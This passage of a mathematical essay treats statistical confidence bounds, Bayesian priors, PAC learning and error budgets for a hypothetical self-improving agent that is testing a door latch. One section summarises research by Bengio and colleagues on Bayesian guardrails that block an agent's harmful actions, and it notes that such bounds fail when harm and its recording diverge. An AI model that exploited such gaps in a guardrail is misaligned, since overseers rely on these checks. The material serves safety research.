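The zero-failure bound applies only to a perfect record of yes-or-no results. Wassily Hoeffding published a much more general inequality in 1963. According to MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, it bounds the probability that a sum of independent quantities is far from its expected value, provided each quantity lies within known limits. For the latch, it bounds the probability that the observed share of failures is below the true rate *p* by at least some margin ε.

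The proof is short. Let X₁, X₂, … be the results, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an opening.

1. Let D be the sum of the *n* differences *p* − Xᵢ. The observed share is too low by at least ε exactly when D is at least *n*ε.
2. For any positive number *t*, this happens exactly when e^(tD) is at least e^(tnε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. The probability is therefore at most the average of e^(tD), divided by e^(tnε).
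3. Because the trials are independent, the average of e^(tD) is the product of *n* separate averages, one for each trial.
4. Each of these averages is at most e^(t²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma for a quantity that has mean zero and varies over a range of length 1. The proof sketched in TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* replaces the curve of the exponential function with the straight line between its endpoints, which lies above the curve.
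5. Together, these steps give a bound of e^(nt²/8 − tnε). It is smallest at *t* = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

Setting e^(−2nε²) to 0.05 for 1,000 trials gives ε ≈ 0.039. If none of the trials failed, the agent can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3.9%. That bound is 13 times the exact one and too high to justify deleting the check.

Both bounds rest on the same record and the same axioms. They differ in how they treat the chance that a latch with a given failure rate opens 1,000 times in a row:

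| True failure rate | Exact chance of 1,000 openings | Hoeffding's upper limit on that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 0.3% | 5.0% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 0.0043% | 82% |
| 3.9% | about 5 in 10¹⁸ | 4.8% |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a latch that fails half the time. The variance of a single trial, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25 for that latch and about 0.003 for one that fails 0.3% of the time. Results from a latch that rarely fails vary so little that a long run without failures is strong evidence against a higher failure rate, but the inequality doesn't take this into account. When *p* is small, the exact chance of *n* trials without a failure falls roughly as e^(−np), while Hoeffding's limit on that chance falls much more slowly, as e^(−2np²). The agent would need about 166,000 trials to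 bring Hoeffding's margin down to 0.3%.

In return, the inequality covers records with failures, which the zero-failure bound does not. If the latch fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound is 5.9%. The agent can also apply the inequality to opening times. If an axiom guarantees that every opening takes between 0 and 2 seconds, the true average time is at most 0.08 seconds above the observed average, again with 95% confidence. The inequality is hard to improve without using more information about the quantities. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that no one improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

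### A guarantee for the procedure

After 1,000 openings, the agent can prove that, for every distribution in M, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim. It can also prove that the procedure's claim on this record was "the failure rate is at most 0.30%". These two theorems do not imply that the claim is true. If the latch fails 1% of the time but happened to open 1,000 times in a row, both theorems are true and the claim is false.

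The 95% refers to all tests, including those that lead to no claim, so it is not the probability that the claim about this latch is true. Suppose a factory makes only latches that fail 1% of the time. About 4 in 100,000 of them pass the 1,000-trial test, so the procedure makes very few claims, but all of them are false. Suppose a second factory makes only latches that fail once in 10,000 trials. About 90% of these pass, and every claim is true. An agent with a latch that has passed has the same record in either case. The share of true claims among latches that pass can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on where the latches come from.

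Campi makes the same distinction with an urn that contains 100 red and white balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball 1,000 times, returning it each time, and uses the share of red draws to estimate the share of red balls in the urn. Before the first draw, a form of Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of more than 99.6% that the estimate will be within 0.08 of the true share, whatever that share is. An estimate of 0.72 would be good if the urn contained 70 red balls but would be one of the rare bad cases if it contained 50, and the 1,000 draws alone do not settle which is true.

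Campi credits his collaborator Simone Garatti with comparing the two points of view to a seller's and a buyer's. A seller of measuring procedures cares how often they work, because this determines prices and policies, while a buyer cares about the one item they are buying. Campi also shows how the seller's guarantee can be worth money. In his example, a bettor wins one unit if the next ball is red, and the organiser sets the price of each bet from 1,000 earlier draws, with a margin for error. An organiser who repeats this with a new urn each time will not lose money in the long run, even though they never learn the exact contents of any urn. A designer who installs the latch procedure in thousands of buildings is in a similar position to the organiser, while an agent with one door is closer to the buyer.

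The same caution applies to predictions. Campi quantifies Popper's picture of science by showing that the probability of *n* confirmations followed immediately by a refutation is at most 1/(*n* + 1). For the latch, the probability of 1,000 openings and then a failure is at most 1/1,001, whatever its failure rate. The exact maximum is about 1 in 2,700, for a latch with a failure rate of 1 in 1,001. These limits apply to the whole sequence of 1,001 results. Once the 1,000 openings have happened, a latch that fails 10% of the time still has a 10% chance of failing next.

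To get a probability for this particular latch, the agent must add prior probabilities for the different failure rates. The result then depends on something beyond the observations, which Campi calls the "inescapable relativism of conditional beliefs".

### Choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data

So far, the agent has fixed its hypothesis before the first trial. In practice, an agent often searches the record first and then adopts a hypothesis that fits. Suppose that at each trial it also records 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the bolt is wet and whether the battery is low. It considers every rule of the form "the latch sticks exactly when all of these conditions hold", one for each subset of the conditions, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 rules.

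A rule's error is the probability that it makes a wrong prediction at a new trial whose conditions come from the same distribution as before. A rule with an error of 1% fits 1,000 independent trials perfectly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0043%. For a single rule chosen in advance, that chance is small enough to ignore. But among a million such rules, about 43 will fit all 1,000 trials on average, and an agent that searches for a rule that fits may well pick one of them.

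In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced the standard way to deal with this, now known as probably approximately correct learning. "Approximately correct" means that the chosen rule has error at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Valiant also required that the learner find its rule in a reasonable computing time. For a finite list of N rules, one of which is exactly right, a short argument gives the number of observations needed.

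1. A rule with an error above ε fits *n* independent observations with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any bad rule fits is therefore at most N e^(−εn).
3. This is at most δ if *n* is at least (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With a million rules, an error of 1% and δ = 0.05, the agent needs (13.8 + 3.0)/0.01 observations, or about 1,700. For one rule fixed in advance, about 300 would be enough. A million candidates require less than six times as much data as one because the number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each doubling of the list adds about 69 observations. With its 1,000 trials, the agent can guarantee an error of at most 1.7%.

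The designer must fix the list before the agent sees the record, and N must count every rule that the agent could have chosen, including those it never examined. The agent needs much less data if it can assume that one rule is exactly right. Without that assumption, there may be no rule that fits the whole record, so the agent has to compare observed error rates instead. If it applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the million rules, it needs about 87,500 observations to claim with 95% confidence that every observed error rate is within one percentage point of the true one.

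Many useful lists are infinite, and for those N gives no bound. For procedures that change their conclusion when, and only when, new observations don't fit it, Campi instead counts how many observations are enough to reproduce the conclusion. In one example, a planner records the homes of 500 randomly chosen residents and draws the smallest convex outline around them. The outline has seven corners, and those seven homes alone would produce the same outline. From this count, Campi calculates that at most 7.05% of the population live outside the outline, with an error probability of one in ten million. The planner doesn't need to know how the population is distributed, but the homes must be independent draws.

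Campi's method also shows, in a very simple case, how choosing a model after seeing the data loosens the bound. A physicist tests 400,000 electrons, finds that all have negative charge, and only then adopts the model "electrons are negative". With an error probability of one in a million, Campi's bound on the share of exceptions is 4.94 × 10⁻⁵. If the physicist had fixed that model in advance, the zero-failure bound would have been about 3.45 × 10⁻⁵.

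### Why the error probability never reaches zero

The agent can use additional trials to tighten its bound or to lower δ. If it keeps δ at 0.05, the bound on the failure rate falls from 0.30% after 1,000 openings to 0.03% after 10,000. If it instead keeps the claim fixed, for example at "the failure rate is at most 1%", δ falls from about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000 openings to about 2 in a billion after 2,000 and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after 10,000.

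The risk of error never reaches zero, because 0.99ⁿ is positive for every *n*. If the designer allows no risk of error (δ = 0), the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 1 − 0^(1/n) = 1, so the agent can claim only that the failure rate is at most 100%.

The agent can bound the latch's failure rate at any confidence level below 100%, but it cannot claim that the latch never fails at any confidence level above 0%. Suppose it makes this claim whenever it has seen 1,000 trials without a failure. A latch that fails once in a million trials passes this test 99.9% of the time, and the claim is then false. As the failure rate gets smaller but stays above zero, the probability of a false claim approaches 1. More trials do not help, because for any number of trials there is a nonzero failure rate so small that the latch will almost certainly pass.

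An error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ also covers only the kind of bad luck that the axioms describe. If the latch contains a counter that locks it after 10,000 openings, its failure rate is not constant, so its distribution is not in M and the calculation does not apply. Repeating the same test gives no evidence against such a counter before the 10,000th opening. A false axiom becomes a more likely source of error than bad luck long before δ is that small.

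## Prior probabilities over possible environments

A 95% confidence level describes how a procedure performs over many records, but an agent with a single door needs to know how likely this latch is to open next time. It can derive an answer if its axioms include a prior, which assigns a weight to each environment the agent considers possible. The weights add up to 1 and express how likely the agent considers each environment before the first trial.

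To take the record into account, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the record in that environment. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the weights again add up to 1. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and its results are the posterior probabilities. Suppose the axioms give a weight of 1/2 to a latch that never fails and 1/2 to a latch that fails 1% of the time. A record of 1,000 openings in a row has probability 1 with the first latch and about 0.00004 with the second, so the posterior probability of the perfect latch is 99.996%.

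The agent can write this arithmetic out as a proof that ends in an exact theorem about degrees of belief. But if the designer adds a third possible latch with the same prior weight, one that fails once in 10,000 trials, the agent can prove just as rigorously that the perfect latch has a probability of only 52%.

### A uniform prior on the failure rate

A list of three latches leaves out almost every possible failure rate. The classical solution is the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Thomas Bayes assumed it in the eighteenth century, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later derived predictions from it. If trials are independent and the failure rate *p* is constant, the chance of *n* openings in a row is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The prediction then follows in two steps.

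1. The average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all rates from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1). Before the first trial, the agent therefore gives 1,000 openings in a row a probability of 1/1,001, and 2,000 openings a probability of 1/2,001.
2. After the first 1,000 openings, the probability of another 1,000 is the second number divided by the first. This is 1001/2001, or just over 50%.

For trial 1,001 alone, the same method gives a probability of 1001/1002, or 99.9%. Hutter (2007) recounts in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the probability of it failing to rise the next day was 1 in 1,826,215.

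The agent can also calculate a probability of about 95% that the latch's failure rate is at most 0.30%. The confidence bound for the same record had almost the same numbers, but this 95% is a degree of belief about one latch and depends on the prior.

A uniform prior depends on which quantity the designer makes it uniform over. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over the square root of the failure rate, rather than over the rate itself, low rates get more weight, and the probability of another 1,000 openings rises from 50% to about 71%. Hutter describes principles that avoid this dependence in simple cases, such as Harold Jeffreys's requirement that a prior respect the symmetries of the problem, but a problem may have no obvious symmetry.

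### Why a universal law gets probability zero

Under the uniform prior, the latch opens on all of the next *k* commands with probability 1001/(1001 + *k*). For a million commands this is about 0.1%, and it approaches zero as *k* grows. The statement "the latch always opens" therefore has probability zero. A longer record would not change this, because the prior assigns probability zero to a failure rate of exactly zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the probability of the record, which leaves it at zero.

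Carnap's inductive logic also makes the agent certain that the latch will eventually fail. Hutter notes that Carnap's confirmation function coincides with a generalised form of Laplace's rule. If the two outcomes are treated alike, the probability that the latch opens on the next trial is (*n* + α)/(*n* + 2α) after *n* openings and no failures, where α is a positive number that determines how slowly the agent learns. The probability of a failure is then α/(*n* + 2α), which shrinks only about as fast as 1/*n*. These probabilities add up without limit over an endless series of trials, so the agent gives zero probability to the latch opening every time. Setting α to zero avoids this, but the agent would then be certain after a single opening that the latch will open on the next trial.

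The problem also arises over a finite lifetime. If the latch will receive 100,000 commands and has opened on the first 1,000, the uniform prior gives a probability of only about 1% that it will open on all the rest. Hutter objects that scientists reason differently. Ornithologists have seen only a tiny fraction of all ravens, yet they are confident that all ravens are black.

One solution is to replace strict laws with claims such as "the failure rate is below 0.5%", which data can confirm under the uniform prior. Hutter considers this reasonable but unattractive. He prefers to give the strict law a nonzero prior probability. If "never fails" gets half of the prior and the uniform prior gets the other half, 1,000 openings without a failure raise the law's probability to 1001/1002. If the law starts at one millionth, the same observations raise it to 0.001.

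| Prior weight on "never fails" | Posterior probability of "never fails" | Probability that the next 1,000 commands all work | Probability that the next command fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 1 in 1,002 |
| One millionth | 0.1% | 50.1% | about 1 in 1,003 |
| One half | 99.9% | 99.95% | about 1 in a million |

Every row uses the same record, which multiplies the odds on the law by 1,001 because that record was certain with a perfect latch but had a probability of 1/1,001 under the uniform prior. An agent that initially gives the law a probability of one in a million needs about a million openings before it considers the law as likely as not.

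These differences matter for some decisions but not others. Deleting the door check is worthwhile if the next command has less than a 0.5% chance of failing, which is true in all three rows. But suppose a rewrite would discard the tool that frees a stuck latch, and the agent must pass the door 1,000 more times. Its chance of never needing the tool is about 50% in the first two rows and 99.95% in the third.

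The predictions in the last row do not depend on a constant failure rate. Suppose half of the prior goes to the perfect latch and half to latches that work until they break for good, with a latch that breaks at trial *k* getting a share 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the second half. The shares of all latches that survive *n* trials then add up to 1/(*n* + 1), as under the uniform prior, so the predictions match the last row exactly as long as the latch keeps opening. If trial 1,001 fails, an agent with the last row's prior expects trial 1,002 to succeed with a probability of 99.8%, while an agent with the new prior is certain that it will fail.

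### Universal priors

If "never fails" deserves its own weight, so do other special values, such as the rate of exactly one half for a fair coin. Hutter continues this reasoning until every computable value has some weight. He then adopts Ray Solomonoff's much broader 1964 proposal, which gives weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can compute (in a technical sense slightly wider than usual). Each environment gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight.

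Suppose the shortest description of a latch that always opens takes 20 bits. The agent then gives this description a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one millionth. If the latch does always open, the failure probabilities that the agent assigns at successive trials add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, however many trials there are. The agent can therefore consider failure more likely than not on at most 27 trials, but it cannot tell from this bound when those trials will come.

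A latch that breaks after 1,000 openings needs a longer program than a steady latch, because the program has to contain the number 1,000. If this takes 10 extra bits, the breaking latch starts with 1/1,024 of the steady latch's weight, and the ratio stays the same through trial 1,000 because both fit the record perfectly. The prior therefore gives the agent a reason to expect "open" rather than "gropen". Hutter shows that an agent with this prior also assigns a higher probability to a failure at trial 2²⁰ than at a typical trial with a number of similar size, because a short program can specify 2²⁰. He finds this odd but not absurd, since programmers had good reason to worry about 1 January 2000.

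Hutter concedes two serious weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, so predictions from short records can be arbitrary. In a language with "gropen" as a basic command, the breaking latch might have the shorter program. Second, no algorithm can compute the prior, because none can find the shortest program in every case.

Defenders of this prior answer both objections. Programs in one universal language can be translated into any other by adding a fixed number of bits, so the weights in two languages differ by at most a constant factor. Agents that start from different languages therefore almost surely come to agree as their shared record grows. Although the prior is not computable, a program can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long it searches for short descriptions.

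By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable environment, and different priors can rule out different environments. If one agent gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to a future in which shared evidence moves the two towards maximal disagreement. Guaranteed convergence therefore requires a prior that no machine can compute, so a designer who wants a usable prior has to choose an approximation, and the effects of that choice may never disappear.

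It is doubtful that a physical machine can have uncomputable beliefs, so the approximation is probably not just a tool for reporting them. A proof-based agent can at least define the uncomputable prior in its axioms. It can also prove lower bounds on the probability of a record by running programs, since each program that outputs the record adds to that probability. But a posterior probability is a ratio, so the agent also needs an upper bound on the denominator, and no algorithm gives tight upper bounds in general.

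### When the true theory is on the list

Universal priors are meant to give the true environment some weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) investigate what an agent can guarantee if its prior does this. They call each candidate environment a theory, and they want to bound the probability that an action causes harm. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The committee's highest estimate of harm is then at least as high as the correct theory's estimate. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the agent also has to weigh them by posterior probability.

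If the theories form a countable list without duplicates, the observations are i.i.d., and the true theory has a prior probability above zero, then with probability 1 the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and after some number N of observations it stays higher than that of any rival.

To estimate the danger of an action, the agent picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. From N onwards, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The chosen theory's estimate is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm.

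The theorem proves that N exists but doesn't give its value. Suppose a latch fails on 2% of commands, and the agent's only other theory, with equal prior weight, is that it fails on 1%. There is a 13% chance that the latch opens on all of its first 100 commands. If it does, the 1% theory is 2.76 times as probable as the true one and has the larger product, so the agent underestimates the risk by half. The error will disappear with more trials, but the agent cannot tell from its record whether it has disappeared yet.

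How long this takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose the true theory predicts that the latch never fails, and a rival predicts one failure in 1,000 trials. After 1,000 openings without a failure, the odds shift to only 2.7 to 1. If the rival instead predicts one failure in a million trials, they shift to 1.001 to 1. Bengio and colleagues note that further assumptions about the prior and the theories would guarantee rates of convergence.

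If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two possibilities, coins with opposite biases. The same happens if the latch really fails half the time but the agent divides its prior equally between failure rates of 30% and 70%. Each opening multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% theory by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. After 1,000 trials, a surplus of 30 openings or 30 failures is ordinary and gives odds of more than 100 billion to one in favour of a false theory. The surplus keeps changing direction, so the agent moves back and forth forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

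### Bounds without the i.i.d. assumption

If the observations are not i.i.d., a true theory with a positive prior can permanently have a lower posterior probability than a false one. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories that differ only about the first observation. The probability that this observation is a 1 is small under the true theory, say 5%, and 100% under the false one. Under both theories, every later observation is a fair coin toss. If the first observation is a 0, it refutes the false theory. If it is a 1, an agent that began with equal weights gives the true theory a probability of 4.8%, and no later observation can change this.

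A weaker guarantee still holds for any error probability δ: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses the inverse of this posterior, which on average never rises from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had a better than 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that value, but a price that never rises on average offers no expected profit.

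The agent can use its posterior over theories to bound the probability of harm. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in this set at every step. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

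The designer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. The prior described earlier puts half its weight on the perfect latch and half on latches that break, so a latch that breaks at trial 1,001 has a prior of only about one in two million. For 95% protection in case that latch is the true one, α has to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With α that small, the set at every trial up to about trial 6,300 also contains a latch that breaks at exactly that trial. An agent that follows the bound would therefore refuse to rely on the latch from the first trial, and might never collect the openings it would need before relying on it.

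Bengio and colleagues also consider two theories that agree on every observation but differ about harm. One is about whether harm has occurred, and the other is about whether the system has recorded it. No observation favours either theory while the recording works. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory, because they still come from the recording process. For the latch, the two theories are "the latch is open" and "the sensor reports an open latch".

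### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Their bandit had ten arms, each with ten random yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Individual rewards varied around this average with a variance of 1.

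The agent began by assigning equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists. It then chose arms at random, favoring those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeded the best arm's average, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The best arm therefore caused an explosion on half of its pulls, and an agent seeking reward tended to choose it. Since the agent's choices depended on earlier rewards, the observations were not i.i.d.

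The experiment compared four guardrails, programs that block an arm if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The first used the i.i.d. rule, and the second used the set of theories defined by α. The third averaged the harm estimates of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The fourth used the true list, which was hidden from the others. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls.

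With a strict threshold, the cheating and averaging guardrails prevented all deaths. With looser thresholds, the averaging guardrail led to slightly more deaths and somewhat less reward than the cheating one. A loose threshold is unsafe even when the probabilities are known exactly, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk of death each have a 93% chance of being fatal.

The performance of the guardrail based on α depended strongly on the value of α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and many episodes ended early. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths but also little reward. Intermediate values performed about as well as simple averaging. The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions were false here, was about as cautious as the α guardrail with a very small α.

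Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above that value. In a separate test without guardrails or deaths, estimates with large values of α still overstated the harm of an arm far more often than the theorem requires. But these overestimates came mainly from the safer arms, and a large α usually led to an underestimate for the most dangerous arm, which exploded half the time. A high overall rate of overestimates can therefore hide underestimates for the most dangerous arm. The agent had the true list among its theories and the correct formula for rewards, so the experiment does not show how the guardrails perform when the true theory is missing.

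### Is a proof worth more than a calculation?

An agent can use its prior to prove that its forecasts are reliable. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, rain falls in the long run on 30% of the days to which it assigns a 30% chance of rain. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (Kim, 2024) draws on Philip Dawid's 1982 theorem that a machine with coherent beliefs gives probability 1 to being well calibrated. Kim calls such a machine "self-assured" and distinguishes this from a true guarantee, which requires the machine to be well calibrated with probability 1 under the probabilities that actually govern the environment.

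The difference is large if the latch breaks after 1,000 openings. An agent with a uniform prior over constant failure rates then assigns a 99.9% probability to the latch opening on the next trial. It lowers this probability after each failure, but it still considers an opening more likely than not for 1,000 trials, and the latch stays shut in all of them. The agent's proof that it is well calibrated is valid, but it assumes a constant failure rate.

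Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a proof-based agent must assume prior probabilities over environments to infer anything about future observations. He adds that it must assume its memory is reliable even to calculate correlations in its record. Since he considers these assumptions arbitrary, he concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He exempts proofs in pure mathematics.

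When two agents have the same prior, a proof adds little to a correct statistical calculation. If one agent proves that the latch has a 1001/1002 probability of never failing, and the other gets the same number from a correctly written statistics program, an engineer has no reason to trust the first agent's door more. The proof rules out mistakes in the derivation, but those may be a small part of the risk. If the assumption of a constant failure rate has a 10% chance of being false, removing a 0.1% chance of a programming error makes little difference.

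His argument goes too far in two places. A proof about the environment does not always need a prior, since the confidence bound for the latch relies on other axioms. Priors are also not all equally arbitrary. A designer who has tested 10,000 latches from the same factory has better grounds for a prior than one who has tested none, but still has to assume that this latch resembles the others.

A defender of proof can also fall back on Schmidhuber's position that the agent can state its assumptions as axioms and reason from them exactly. Other people can then dispute the assumptions one by one. A proof can also cover many priors at once. For example, the agent can prove that 1,000 openings without a failure make "never fails" more likely than not for every prior that gives this law a weight of at least one in 1,000 and spreads the rest evenly over the failure rates. Two engineers who disagree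 about the weight can both accept that theorem, as long as neither goes below one in 1,000 and both accept that the failure rate is constant.

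## How error adds up across proofs and repeated tests

Suppose the agent has to drive down a corridor with 50 doors. It has tested every latch, and for each one it can claim with 99% confidence that the latch fails rarely enough to rely on. To plan the trip, it would like to use the 50 claims as lemmas (intermediate results) in a proof and leave out the words "with 99% confidence".

Once an agent has derived "B" by modus ponens, it can use "B" in any later proof without mentioning the premises again. Philosophers call this step detachment. It is harmless in deductive logic because if the axioms are true, so is "B". But a claim with a 1% probability of error still has that probability after the agent stops writing it down, and a proof that uses 50 such claims can go wrong in 50 places.

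### The lottery paradox

In *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), the philosopher Henry Kyburg examined the rule that one may accept any claim that is probable enough, for example above 99%. Consider a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, of which exactly one wins. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 99.9%, so the rule permits accepting it, and likewise for every other ticket. Together, the accepted claims imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will.

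Suppose a factory announces that exactly one latch in a batch of 200 has a cracked bolt, but doesn't know which. Each latch has a 99.5% probability of being intact, which is high enough for the agent to accept "latch 1 is intact", "latch 2 is intact" and so on. From these it derives that no bolt is cracked. Since the factory's announcement is one of its axioms, the agent now has a contradiction and can "prove" that any rewrite is useful. With a stricter threshold of 99.9%, the same problem arises in a batch of 2,000.

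Kyburg removed the contradiction by giving up the principle that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept both together. This is awkward for an agent that works by proof, since modus ponens already combines two premises. The agent could instead accept only claims with a probability of 100%, but it would then have no lemmas about latches, because no record reduces the probability of error to zero.

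The corridor has no axiom stating that one of the 50 latches is bad, so the agent will not reach an outright contradiction. Its position is closer to that of the author in David Makinson's paradox of the preface (1965), who believes every sentence in his book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, because his earlier books did. The practical solution is to keep the lemmas and track their error probabilities.

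### The union bound

The union bound, used earlier for finite lists of hypotheses, also applies to lemmas. The probability that at least one lemma is false is at most the sum of their error probabilities. For 50 lemmas with a 1% error probability each, that sum is 50%, so the agent can guarantee only 50% confidence that all of them are true.

The probability that all 50 lemmas are true depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If they always occur together, it is 99%. If no two ever occur together, it is 50%. The union bound holds in all of these cases, so the agent doesn't need an axiom about how its errors are related and can base all 50 claims on the same record.

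To get 95% confidence in the whole proof, the agent can set a total error probability of 0.05, called an error budget, and divide it equally among the 50 lemmas, so that each has an error probability of δ = 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of trials needed for a given margin is proportional to ln(1/δ), so each lemma needs ln(1000)/ln(20) ≈ 2.3 times as many trials as a single claim at δ = 0.05.

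The zero-failure bound scales in nearly the same way. With δ = 0.001, 1,000 openings without a failure show only that the latch fails at most 0.69% of the time. Deleting the door check is worthwhile when the failure rate is below 0.5%, so 1,000 openings, which were enough for a single latch, are too few when the latch is one of 50. The agent needs 1,379 openings in a row to lower the bound to 0.5%, and about 2,300 to restore the original 0.30%.

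### Rules with exceptions

Even if all 50 lemmas are true, the plan may fail, because "the latch fails at most 0.30% of the time" allows for some failures. These allowed failure rates add up separately from the error probabilities. Leslie Valiant's *Robust Logics* (2000) deals with this problem in a system that learns rules from examples and then reasons with them. Brendan Juba develops the approach in *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning* (2013) under the name PAC semantics, after probably approximately correct learning.

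In PAC semantics, a formula is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in a case drawn from a fixed distribution. If a conclusion follows by ordinary logic from premises with error rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, its error rate is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …. The union bound gives this sum, because the conclusion can be false only in a case where at least one premise is false.

For example, suppose "if the command goes out, the motor runs" holds in 99% of trials, and so does "if the motor runs, the latch opens". Then "if the command goes out, the latch opens" holds in at least 98% of trials. Only the error rates of the premises are added, and the steps of the proof add no error, so the conclusion of a thousand-line proof from these two premises would still fail in at most 2% of trials.

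If each of the corridor's 50 latches has opened about 2,300 times without a failure, the agent can claim that each one's failure rate is at most 0.30%, with error probability δ = 0.001. Over the 50 latches, the bounds add up to 15% and the error probabilities to 5%. So after about 115,000 openings without a failure, the agent can claim with 95% confidence only that at most 15% of its trips will meet a stuck latch.

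If the agent collected that record on 2,300 complete trips down the corridor, it can get a much lower bound by testing the conclusion directly. Since no latch stuck on any of them, the zero-failure bound for a whole trip is 0.13%. The sum of 15% covers the case where every latch sticks as often as its own bound permits and no two ever stick on the same trip, but such a corridor would almost never produce 2,300 clean trips in a row.

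To judge a conclusion, Juba's algorithm goes through the recorded cases and looks in each for a short proof of the conclusion from the observed facts and any background knowledge. The share of cases with such a proof, minus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, is a lower bound on how often the conclusion holds. The algorithm never has to write down the intermediate rules or add up their errors, but it needs cases that bear on the whole conclusion. If a route passes through doors in five different buildings and nobody has yet driven it from end to end, the agent can only bound the error by adding up the errors of the individual rules.

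### A search that never ends

A proof for one trip has a fixed number of lemmas, but a search for improvements has no fixed number of tests. The Searcher in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs for as long as the machine does, and if its candidate rewrites depend on statistical claims, each rewrite needs a test. Suppose none of the candidates is any good, and the agent tests each one on new data with exactly a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. After 14 independent tests, the agent is more likely than not to have accepted at least one bad rewrite. After 100 tests the probability is 99.4%, and it approaches 100% as the search continues.

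The agent can't divide the budget equally if it doesn't know how many tests there will be. It can instead give each test a smaller share than the one before, with the shares shrinking fast enough that even infinitely many add up to no more than δ. For example, it can give test number *k* the share δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)). This equals δ/*k* − δ/(*k* + 1), so the middle terms cancel when the shares are added, and the total never exceeds δ. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the thousandth about 0.000005%. The number of trials a test needs grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by its share, so the thousandth test needs about 5.6 times as many trials as a single test at 5%.

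Such a schedule is easy to get wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of δ/(2*k* log²(*k* + 1)), which looks suitable but sums to about 1.69δ. An agent that used it with a nominal budget of 5% would really have a budget of almost 8.5%, and nothing in its record would show the mistake.

The budget has to cover every test on new data, including those that lead to a rejection, but not candidates that the agent only tried on old data. An agent can compare a thousand rewrites on its existing record, pick the best, and test that one on fresh trials, using only one share of the budget. The earlier bound for a million candidate rules had to count all of them because the agent chose a rule and judged it on the same record.

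### Looking at the data more than once

Repetition can also add error within a single test. Suppose a candidate rewrite contains a new routine for driving the latch's motor. The agent tries the old and new routines under the same conditions and scores each pair of trials: +1 if only the new routine opened the latch, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. Because the scores lie between −1 and 1, the agent can use Hoeffding's inequality and accept the new routine if its average score after *n* pairs is above √(2 ln(1/α)/*n*), where α is the error probability for this test. This threshold is valid only if the agent fixes *n* in advance.

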